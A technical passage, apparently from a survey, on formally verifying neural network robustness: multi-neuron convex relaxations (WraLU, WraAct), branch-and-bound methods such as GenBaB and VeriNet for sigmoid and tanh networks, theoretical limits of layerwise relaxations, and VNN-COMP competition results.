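| $2+x_1+x_2 \ge 0$ | 2 | 0 | $2y_1 \le 2+x_1+x_2$ |
| $2+x_1-x_2 \ge 0$ | 2 | 0 | $2y_1 \le 2+x_1-x_2$ |
| $2-x_1+x_2 \ge 0$ | 0 | 2 | $2y_1 \le 2+x_1+x_2$ |
| $2-x_1-x_2 \ge 0$ | 0 | 2 | $2y_1 \le 2+x_1-x_2$ |
| $1.2-x_2 \ge 0$ | 0 | 0 | $x_2 \le 1.2$ |

The second output starts from the three different inequalities in the last column. The first two both become $y_1+y_2 \le \frac12(x_1+x_2)+1$, and the third becomes $y_2 \le 0.375x_2+0.75$. These two upper bounds and the four lower bounds are the same six inequalities that SBLM produced, so WraLU reaches the exact hull here without computing any intermediate hull.

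WraLU is not exact in general. Take three ReLUs whose input region is the tetrahedron with corners (−1, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The exact hull has the upper bound $y_1 \le \frac12(x_1+1)$, but WraLU finds no upper bound on $y_1$. Each of the tetrahedron's four faces has corners at both $x_1=-1$ and $x_1=1$, so both values of $\beta$ are zero. Adding the redundant inequality $x_1 \ge -1$ to the input constraints fixes this, because tilting it gives the missing bound. The description of an octahedral region always includes such limits, so it suits WraLU better than a minimal description would.

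### The cost of WraLU and its results on ReLU

Ma and colleagues give a running time of $O(d^2 n_a n_v)$ for WraLU on an input region with $n_a$ inequalities and $n_v$ corners in $d$ dimensions. PDDM's bound for a single merge contains $n_a^4$. WraLU's bound assumes that the corners are already known, and finding them can take exponential time. WraLU finds them once, in the input space, and then only has to append the true outputs.

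The number of inequalities is also limited, because each input inequality produces at most one new one. For three neurons, an octahedral region gives at most 26 upper inequalities and 6 lower ones, or 32 in total. PDDM averaged 44 on the ReLU groups that Müller and colleagues measured.

On randomly generated input regions with two to four dimensions, WraLU was up to 30 times faster than SBLM with PDDM and produced up to 30% fewer inequalities. Ma and colleagues give its precision as 0.4 to 0.7 times that of SBLM with PDDM, where lower is better. If these are ratios of volumes, PDDM's regions were at least 1.4 times as large as the exact hulls, because WraLU's regions contain those hulls. Müller and colleagues found PDDM's regions only about 5% larger than the exact hulls on groups from a real network. Tests on random regions may therefore overstate what a verifier would gain in practice.

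Inside PRIMA, WraLU produced tighter ReLU hulls than the original routine but certified about as many images. Verification took as little as half the time, partly because the LP solver had fewer constraints to process.

### Two linear pieces around a sigmoid

WraLU's corner test fails for a sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$. The line through the curve's two endpoints passes the test as an upper bound, but at $x = 1$ its height is 0.690, below the sigmoid's 0.731. The test works for upper bounds only if the function is convex, and the sigmoid is concave to the right of 0.

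WraAct avoids this with what Ma, Wang and Bai call double-linear-piece functions. In the corner test, a convex two-piece function that stays above the curve can replace it for upper bounds, and a concave one that stays below can replace it for lower bounds. Any convex two-piece function is a linear function plus a constant and a positive multiple of a ReLU, so WraLU's construction applies directly.

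Many pairs of functions meet these conditions. The simplest choice for the sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$ uses the tangent at 0, with slope 0.25, and the two chords that PRIMA uses, which both have slope 0.190:

$$U(x) = \max\left(\tfrac12+0.190x,\ \tfrac12+0.25x\right), \qquad L(x) = \min\left(\tfrac12+0.190x,\ \tfrac12+0.25x\right).$$

To the left of 0, $U$ is the chord and $L$ is the tangent, and to the right they swap. The sigmoid lies between $L$ and $U$ everywhere. WraAct may use different lines, so the numbers below illustrate the construction and do not measure the tool's performance.

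At the two ends of the interval, $U$ is 0.119 and 1, and $L$ is 0 and 0.881. The corner test therefore gives

$$0.440+0.220x \;\le\; y \;\le\; 0.560+0.220x.$$

These two lines are 0.119 apart and enclose an area of 0.477. That is less than PRIMA's 0.683 but more than twice the area between the best single pair of lines. The two-piece functions overshoot at the ends, where $U$ reaches 1 although the sigmoid is only 0.881. Ordinary single-neuron lines can cut off the excess:

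| Inequalities for one sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$ | Area |
|---|---|
| PRIMA's hull of two pieces | 0.683 |
| From the two-piece functions | 0.477 |
| The same, plus the tangents at −2 and 2 | 0.353 |
| The same, plus the lines from each endpoint that touch the curve at ±0.917 | 0.188 |
| Exact hull | 0.179 |

In the fourth row, the lines from the two-piece functions are redundant. For a single neuron, these functions add nothing to what good tangents already provide.

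### Two neurons

The two-piece functions become useful when the region has to relate two neurons. Take the two tanh neurons on the full diamond, where $|x_1|+|x_2| \le 2$. The chord from −2 to 0 has slope 0.482 and the tangent at 0 has slope 1, so the upper function is

$$U(x) = \max(0.482x,\ x) = 0.482x + 0.518\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

On this diamond, the two ReLUs sum to at most $\frac12(x_1+x_2)+1$. Inserting this into $U(x_1)+U(x_2)$ gives

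$$y_1+y_2 \le 0.741(x_1+x_2)+0.518.$$

The step is sound because both outputs have positive coefficients, so replacing each $U(x_i)$ with the smaller $y_i$ preserves the inequality. By symmetry, the lower functions bound the same expression below by −0.518.

The next table compares this with the other regions at two points of the diamond.

| Largest $y_1+y_2$ allowed | At (0, 0) | At (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
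| PRIMA's lines, with an exact hull routine | 1.645 | −0.141 |
| One line per neuron, from the left endpoint and touching the curve | 0.398 | −0.765 |
| The joint inequality from $U$ | 0.518 | −0.964 |
| The last two together | 0.398 | −0.964 |
| Exact joint hull | 0.314 | −0.964 |
| True value | 0 | −1.523 |

At (−1, −1), the joint inequality is as tight as the exact hull. Both neurons are on the convex side of their curves there, so they behave much like ReLUs. At (0, 0), the joint inequality is weaker than the separate lines, because a convex function above the curve has to overshoot on the right. No single rule for the lines does well at both points, but an LP can use both kinds of inequality together.

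The values in the fourth row are far lower than those in the first. At (0, 0), all of that improvement comes from better single-neuron lines. At (−1, −1), the lines account for about three quarters of it and the joint inequality for the rest.

### What the factor of 150 can mean

Ma, Wang and Bai report that, on average across their tests, WraAct is 400 times faster and 150 times more precise than SBLM with PDDM, with half as many constraints. The activations include sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. The *WraAct* project page describes the 150 as an average "under the paper's precision metric" but does not define the metric.

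If the metric compares volumes, the factor is less dramatic than it sounds. A group of three neurons has a six-dimensional region, and a volume 150 times smaller means that each direction shrinks by a factor of about 2.3. The better lines alone could produce such a ratio. In the single-sigmoid example, PRIMA's hull has 3.6 times the area of the region in the fourth row of the table. When the pre-activations fill a box, the volume ratio is this number raised to the power of the group size:

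| Neurons in the group | Volume of PRIMA's region relative to the tighter one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 174 |

An average over group sizes would therefore depend mostly on the largest groups. An average over activations would also hide that max-pooling has less room for improvement, because PRIMA's bounds for it are exact.

The results on ReLU also suggest this. For ReLU, the lines on each piece are exact, and WraLU was 1.4 to 2.5 times as precise as SBLM with PDDM. WraAct uses a closely related construction but gains a factor of 150 on average, so most of the difference probably comes from how it bounds the curves. WraAct's regions still contain the curved hull, so any volume they exclude from PRIMA's regions was avoidable.

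It is also hard to tell how much time the 400-fold speedup saves. PRIMA needs about 10 milliseconds for a group of three tanh neurons, so a method 400 times faster would take 25 microseconds. An article on the later *WraAct* library, a separate implementation in Python, gives 1.27 milliseconds for three tanh neurons, about eight times faster than PRIMA. The machines and the code differ, and large groups, where SBLM is slowest, can dominate an average.

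For the 6×100 networks, PRIMA spent about two minutes on a hard image, including an estimated 8 seconds computing hulls. Making the hull computation 400 times faster would save less than 10% of the total time. Halving the number of constraints may matter more, since it shortens every LP.

WraAct can also handle groups of eight neurons in under 10 seconds. An octahedral region for eight neurons has up to 6,560 inequalities, and SBLM would have to split it into 256 parts. But Ma, Li and Bai had already reported the same limit for WraLU. It is unclear whether groups this large are useful, because PRIMA certified no more ReLU images with groups of four than with groups of three.

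### Certified images

The verification results are more direct evidence. On benchmarks of 100 samples, adding WraAct's constraints to a single-neuron verifier raised the number of certified samples from under 10 to over 40. WraAct also certified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. It finished each sample within a minute on 22,000-neuron residual networks, which are deep networks with connections that skip layers.

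WraAct is sound, so on the benchmark with the largest gap, at least 20 of PRIMA's failures were due to PRIMA rather than the network. The gap was smaller on other benchmarks. The test seems to have been harder than PRIMA's own test, in which DeepPoly alone certified 16 to 43 images per network.

On ReLU networks, WraLU replaced PRIMA's hull routine and certified about as many images. WraAct also replaces the lines around the curves and can certify up to 20 more. This fits the earlier estimate that PRIMA loses much more to its lines than to PDDM. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lines, because it does not hold the groups, the refinement of pre-activation bounds and the LP solver fixed.

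Several sources of error remain in WraAct. Its two-piece functions differ from the curve. In the diamond example, the combined inequalities allow a sum of 0.398 at the centre, where the exact joint hull allows 0.314. A corner test also cannot find every side of the hull in higher dimensions, as the tetrahedron shows. Like any method that works on separate groups, WraAct is also affected by errors in the groups' input regions and pre-activation bounds.

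### Follow-up work

The *WraAct* project page links to the code and an archived copy of the experiments so that other researchers can rerun them, but no independent reproduction appears to have been published. The main extension is Ma's Python library, which covers seven types of activation and supplies constraints to a verification framework called rover. *Support Triangle Machine*, presented in June 2025, pursues a related goal with a different method, lifting existing single-neuron approximations into more precise multi-neuron ones.

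Anyone who builds on the library should check its soundness first. The article about *WraAct* describes a procedure that evaluates the activation on a grid of inputs and takes the convex hull of the resulting points. This hull leaves out parts of the curve, but the procedure treats it as containing the whole curve. With 10 equal steps on $[-2, 2]$, for example, the hull allows a sigmoid output of at most 0.729 at input 1, where the true output is 0.731. A certificate based on such a region could therefore be false.

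The article also reports that the library passes tests on 10,000 random inputs. On this interval, about 60% of random inputs would fall outside the hull of the grid points, so such a test would expose the error. The code therefore probably differs from the article's description, perhaps by relying on tangent lines, which the article also mentions.

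## Branch and bound: splitting during the proof

Branch and bound keeps a simple pair of lines around each neuron and spends its computing time on separate cases, whereas PRIMA and WraAct spend theirs on tighter regions for groups of neurons. When a proof fails, the verifier splits one neuron's input range in two and bounds the margin again in each half, where the lines are tighter. It drops a case once the lower bound on the margin is positive and keeps splitting the others, and if no case remains, the network is robust.

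### What a split gains when the parts stay separate

SBLM also splits input ranges, but it then merges the parts into one convex region, which fills in the space between them. Branch and bound keeps the parts separate. The table compares the two approaches for a sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$, cut into equal pieces. On each piece, the chord bounds the sigmoid on one side and the tangent at the midpoint bounds it on the other.

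| Pieces | Total area as separate cases | Area after merging into one hull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best pair of lines) | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.179 |

No merged region can be smaller than the exact hull, whose area is 0.179. Two separate cases already have a smaller total area, and each further halving divides the total by about four.

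The disadvantage of branch and bound is that it must bound the margin again for every case, and splitting $n$ neurons once each can produce $2^n$ cases. It is therefore practical only when a few well-chosen splits are enough. SBLM's splits, by contrast, stay inside a group, so a layer with 130 groups of three neurons has about 1,000 parts but still needs only one LP per margin.

### Where to cut a neuron's range

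A ReLU has one natural cut, at 0, because it is linear on both sides. For an S-shaped neuron, any point is possible.

Henriksen and Lomuscio's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* describes VeriNet, an early verifier that splits sigmoid and tanh neurons. It splits a neuron's input range at the point where the activation is halfway between its values at the two ends. It estimates how much the gap between each neuron's bounding lines contributes to the error at the output, and splits the neuron that contributes most. Before each split, it also searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, because a real one would end the proof attempt.

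VeriNet's cutting rule can leave more error than a simple cut in the middle. On $[0, 5]$ the sigmoid rises quickly and then flattens out, so the rule cuts close to the left end:

| Cut of $[0, 5]$ | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| None | 0.887 |
| At 1.08 (VeriNet's rule) | 0.340 |
| At 2.5 (the middle) | 0.209 |
| At 2.05 (smallest total area) | 0.182 |

Even on the symmetric range $[-2, 2]$, cutting at about 1.2 or −1.2 is better than cutting at the inflection point, 0, with a total of 0.151 instead of 0.163. The sigmoid is almost straight around 0, so one long piece can cover that part with little error, leaving a short piece for one of the curved ends.

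### GenBaB, step by step

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends branch and bound to almost any nonlinear function. Its method, GenBaB, is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN and bounds each case by backsubstitution.

Before verifying any image, GenBaB builds a table of cuts for a grid of possible ranges $[l, u]$. For each range, it stores the cut $p$ that minimises the total area between the lines on $[l, p]$ and $[p, u]$. During a proof, it looks up the closest range in the table, and cuts in the middle if the stored point falls outside the actual range. Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid networks and 55 for tanh, and GenBaB reuses the same table for every image.

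GenBaB first bounds the margin for the whole input region without splitting. If the bound is positive, GenBaB stops. Otherwise, it starts a list of open cases, each consisting of lower and upper limits for all pre-activations.

To choose a neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the bound that each possible split would give, because computing the true bounds would take too long. Splitting a neuron changes only the lines of the activation that follows it, so GenBaB can reuse the stored backsubstitution from the output down to that activation and insert the new lines. This gives a lower bound on the margin in terms of that layer's pre-activations.

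GenBaB then takes a shortcut through the earlier layers. During the first attempt, it saved linear bounds for each pre-activation $z$ in terms of the network's input $x$:

$$\underline{w}\cdot x + \underline{b} \;\le\; z \;\le\; \overline{w}\cdot x + \overline{b}.$$

Inserting these bounds leaves an expression that depends only on $x$, so its minimum over the input box is easy to compute. Shi and colleagues call this rule Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS). BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops the calculation earlier and ignores the remaining linear terms, so its estimate is less precise.

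**Bound both halves.** After the cut, the chosen neuron has a shorter range and tighter lines. The cut also restricts which inputs belong to each case, and GenBaB uses this through a Lagrange multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. In the case $z \le p$, the term $\beta(z-p)$ is never positive, so adding it to the margin can only lower it:

$$\min_{x \in C,\; z \le p} h(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \min_{x \in C}\big(h(x) + \beta\,(z - p)\big),$$

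where $h$ is the margin and $C$ is the input box. For example, suppose the margin is at least $1.5 + z$ and $z$ ranges over $[-2, 2]$. The bound without a split is −0.5. In the case $z \ge 0$, the corresponding term is $-\beta z$, and $\beta = 1$ cancels $z$ and raises the bound to 1.5. Every choice of $\beta$ is sound, so a poor choice can only weaken the bound.

GenBaB saves time by leaving the limits on all other pre-activations unchanged. VeriNet recomputes them for the layers after the split, which takes longer but can tighten the lines there too.

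GenBaB removes the cases with a positive bound, puts the rest back on the list, and repeats until the list is empty or time runs out. It processes many cases at once on a GPU.

### Results on PRIMA's networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on the same eight MNIST networks and radii that Müller and colleagues had used for PRIMA, with a limit of 300 seconds for branch and bound. They copied PRIMA's counts from its paper and ran VeriNet themselves. The last column is the number of images on which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can certify more.

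| Network, ε | PRIMA | VeriNet | CROWN | α,β-CROWN without splits | GenBaB | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100, 0.015 | 53 | 65 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200, 0.012 | 73 | 81 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100, 0.015 | 56 | 56 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall, 0.014 | 51 | – | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100, 0.006 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
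| Tanh 6×200, 0.002 | 68 | 30 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100, 0.006 | 52 | 16 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh ConvSmall, 0.005 | 30 | – | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

GenBaB certified more images than PRIMA on every network, 585 in total against 444. Splitting contributed only 32 of the 141 additional certificates, because α,β-CROWN certified 553 images without splits, using tuned slopes and jointly tuned pre-activation bounds.

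The convolutional networks are the most informative, because PRIMA did not refine its pre-activation bounds on them. Plain CROWN, with one fixed pair of lines per neuron, certified 65 and 55 images on these networks, while PRIMA's joint constraints certified 51 and 30. This is strong evidence that PRIMA failed to certify many images because of the lines it takes from DeepPoly. But CROWN's lines are not always better. On the two six-layer tanh networks, CROWN certified only 18 and 24 images, while DeepPoly certified 38 and 39.

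The attack found counterexamples for only 22 of the correctly classified images, so they account for few of PRIMA's 344 failures. At least 141 of the other failures are due to loose bounds, since GenBaB certified those images. For the remaining 181 images, GenBaB found no proof and the attack found no counterexample.

Splitting did not help verify any more images on the sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100 networks. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds are too loose for splitting to fix, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust.

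They also found a problem with a published result. An earlier method built on the verifier Marabou reportedly certified 96 images on the sigmoid 9×100 network, but only 92 have no known counterexample. If both teams used the same images and network, at least four of those certificates must be false.

### Harder images and the effect of each step

For a second test, Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with attacked images and set ε to 1/255. They removed every image that CROWN could certify or that an attack could make the network misclassify, and kept 100 images per network. The time limit was again 300 seconds.

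| Network | No splits | Splits chosen by adapted BaBSR | Splits chosen by BBPS | BBPS and prepared cuts (GenBaB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting raised the total from 157 to 255 images. The choice of which neuron to split mattered most. Replacing BaBSR with BBPS added 71 images, while the prepared cuts added only four. The small gain from the cuts is consistent with the small difference in area between the middle cut and the best cut in the sigmoid examples above. The prepared cuts helped more in networks that use the sine function, whose curve is less regular.

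PRIMA's joint constraints certified none of these 600 images, all of which CROWN's simple lines had failed to certify. This selection makes PRIMA's result look worse than it is, because it leaves out any images that both methods would have certified.

Larger networks gain less from splitting. With four sigmoid layers, the gain falls from 30 images at 100 neurons per layer to 8 at 500. In a larger network, each split removes a smaller share of the total error because more neurons contribute to that error, and each bound takes longer to compute.

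### No convex relaxation is exact for every network

Branch and bound has a theoretical advantage that better hull algorithms cannot remove. The tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately computes the exact convex hull of all the neurons in a layer together. Mao and colleagues prove that for any input polytope and any error $T$, there is a ReLU network on which this relaxation misses the true minimum by at least $T$.

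The proof splits a network into two parts. The first part maps the input region to a set that is not convex, so the set's convex hull contains points that the network cannot reach. The second part has a lower output at one of these points than at any reachable point. The relaxation has to include that point, so its lower bound is too low. Scaling up the final weights makes the error as large as desired.

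The layerwise result extends to every continuous activation that is not a polynomial, including sigmoid and tanh. Networks with these activations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as needed, so they can approximate both parts of the construction. The theorem applies even to the exact curved hull of a whole layer, which has none of the looseness that straight-line bounds add.

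Treating several layers together does not solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues consider relaxations that compute exact hulls over overlapping windows of consecutive layers, where each window covers a fixed fraction of the network's depth. The error can still be arbitrarily large unless the window covers the whole network, and computing that hull is as hard as the original problem.

For ReLU, the proof inserts extra layers that pass their input on unchanged, which separates the two parts by more than one window. Sigmoid and tanh layers always change their input, so the proof needs two conditions on the activation:

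- The activation never gives the same output for two different inputs.
- For some $a < b$, its value at the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ is the average of its values at $a$ and $b$.

Sigmoid and tanh satisfy both conditions. For example, the sigmoid maps −2, 0 and 2 to 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881, which are evenly spaced, so an affine layer can map them back to −2, 0 and 2. The network can repeat this for any number of layers. If two reachable points start at −2 and 2 in every coordinate, the unreachable point halfway between them stays halfway between them in every layer. The convex set for any window within these layers must include that point, because it contains both real runs and therefore their average. The first condition ensures that the point remains unreachable.

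These theorems establish that bad networks exist, but not how common they are. Absolute error is also easy to enlarge by scaling up the last layer, which enlarges the true margin too. For ReLU, Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large even relative to the network's true output range, but their extension to sigmoid and tanh covers only absolute error.

### What partitioning changes

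Partitioning the input can remove all of the error for ReLU. The layerwise relaxation is exact on a part of the input region if every layer maps that part to a convex polytope. In the earlier ReLU network whose output is always 0, the error came from the triangle that the hull adds between two line segments. If the verifier splits the input at 0, each half produces a single segment, which is convex, so the bound is exact.

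Mao and colleagues also prove that, to guarantee exact bounds, branch and bound never needs more parts with exact layer hulls than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. In practice, a verifier can stop before the bounds are exact, as soon as it has proved the margin positive. The theorem also leaves out the time spent computing the hulls, which can exceed the time saved by using fewer parts.

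Mao and colleagues recommend trying multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound. They write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, but their reference list includes a 2022 paper by Ferrari and colleagues that combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations.

Their results on partitioning cover only ReLU networks, and the condition for exactness usually fails for S-shaped activations. For example, two sigmoid neurons that compute $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(2x)$ map every interval of $x$ to a curved arc, which is not convex however short it is.

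### Completeness or convergence

Splitting therefore does not make a verifier complete for sigmoid and tanh, as it does for ReLU. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet verifies every robust ReLU network with $N$ neurons after at most $2^N$ cases, but they claim only soundness for sigmoid and tanh.

What splitting can provide is convergence. On a piece of width $w$ on one side of 0, the chord and the midpoint tangent of the sigmoid are at most about $0.012\,w^2$ apart. If the verifier keeps shortening the ranges of all neurons in every open case, and solves each case accurately, its bound approaches the true minimum margin. There are then three possibilities:

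| True minimum margin | What happens with unlimited time and exact arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Positive | The bound becomes positive after finitely many splits, and the proof succeeds |
| Negative | A search that tests points throughout the input region eventually finds a counterexample |
| Exactly 0 | The splitting may never end |

Only the last case prevents a decision, so allowing a small tolerance makes the problem decidable. Without a tolerance, the verifier would have to detect when an expression containing exponentials is exactly zero, which leads back to Tarski's open problem.

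Convergence also depends on how the verifier chooses its splits. A rule that always prefers the same few neurons could leave another neuron's error unreduced. Splitting the input box avoids this, because a smaller box narrows every neuron's range at once. However, halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image just once would give $2^{784}$ boxes.

Even when branch and bound is guaranteed to finish, it can take too long. A sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$ needs 14 equal pieces, each about 0.29 wide, to bring the lines around it within 0.001 of each other everywhere. Ten such neurons have $14^{10}$, or about 290 billion, combinations of pieces, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs. Splitting only where the proof fails avoids most of these combinations when the margin is large, but not when it is close to zero.

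Floating-point precision also limits how far a verifier can split. VeriNet returns a separate result, "underflow", when it cannot split any further at the available precision and still has no answer.

### How the leading verifiers handle these activations

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It won again in 2026, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279, and PyRAT came third with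 1,814.

In both years, the most successful approach was to propagate linear bounds on a GPU and split when the bounds were too loose. The tools differ in what they split:

| Tool | Treatment of sigmoid and tanh, according to its developers |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Tunes the lines and splits the neurons with GenBaB |
| PyRAT | Encloses sigmoid outputs in zonotopes (a type of symmetric polytope); splits the inputs of small networks, and ReLU neurons in larger ones |
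| Vibecheck | Describes tuned slopes for ReLU only, and a general splitting procedure |
| Bright, nnenum | Support or target ReLU networks only |

None of the 2026 descriptions mentions convex hulls for groups of sigmoid or tanh neurons. The closest technique is α,β-CROWN's cutting planes, extra linear constraints that can involve several neurons.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap gives a rough idea of what splitting adds, but the tools also differ in other ways, and most of the benchmarks use ReLU.

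The competition provides little evidence on sigmoid and tanh. Ladner and colleagues list sigmoid in only four benchmarks, which contain 407 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, and they list tanh in none. One of the four listings, for the object detector Yolo, may be unreliable, because its input size does not match the images in the benchmark's description. The other three benchmarks cover networks for computer systems, power grids and shifted images. The power-grid benchmark combines sigmoid with ReLU, sine and multiplication. Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on 23 problems from an earlier version of this benchmark. GenBaB proved 22, and an attack had already found a counterexample for the other. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 16. Splitting only the ReLUs with the same BBPS rule raised this to 21, so splitting the other functions as well proved one more.
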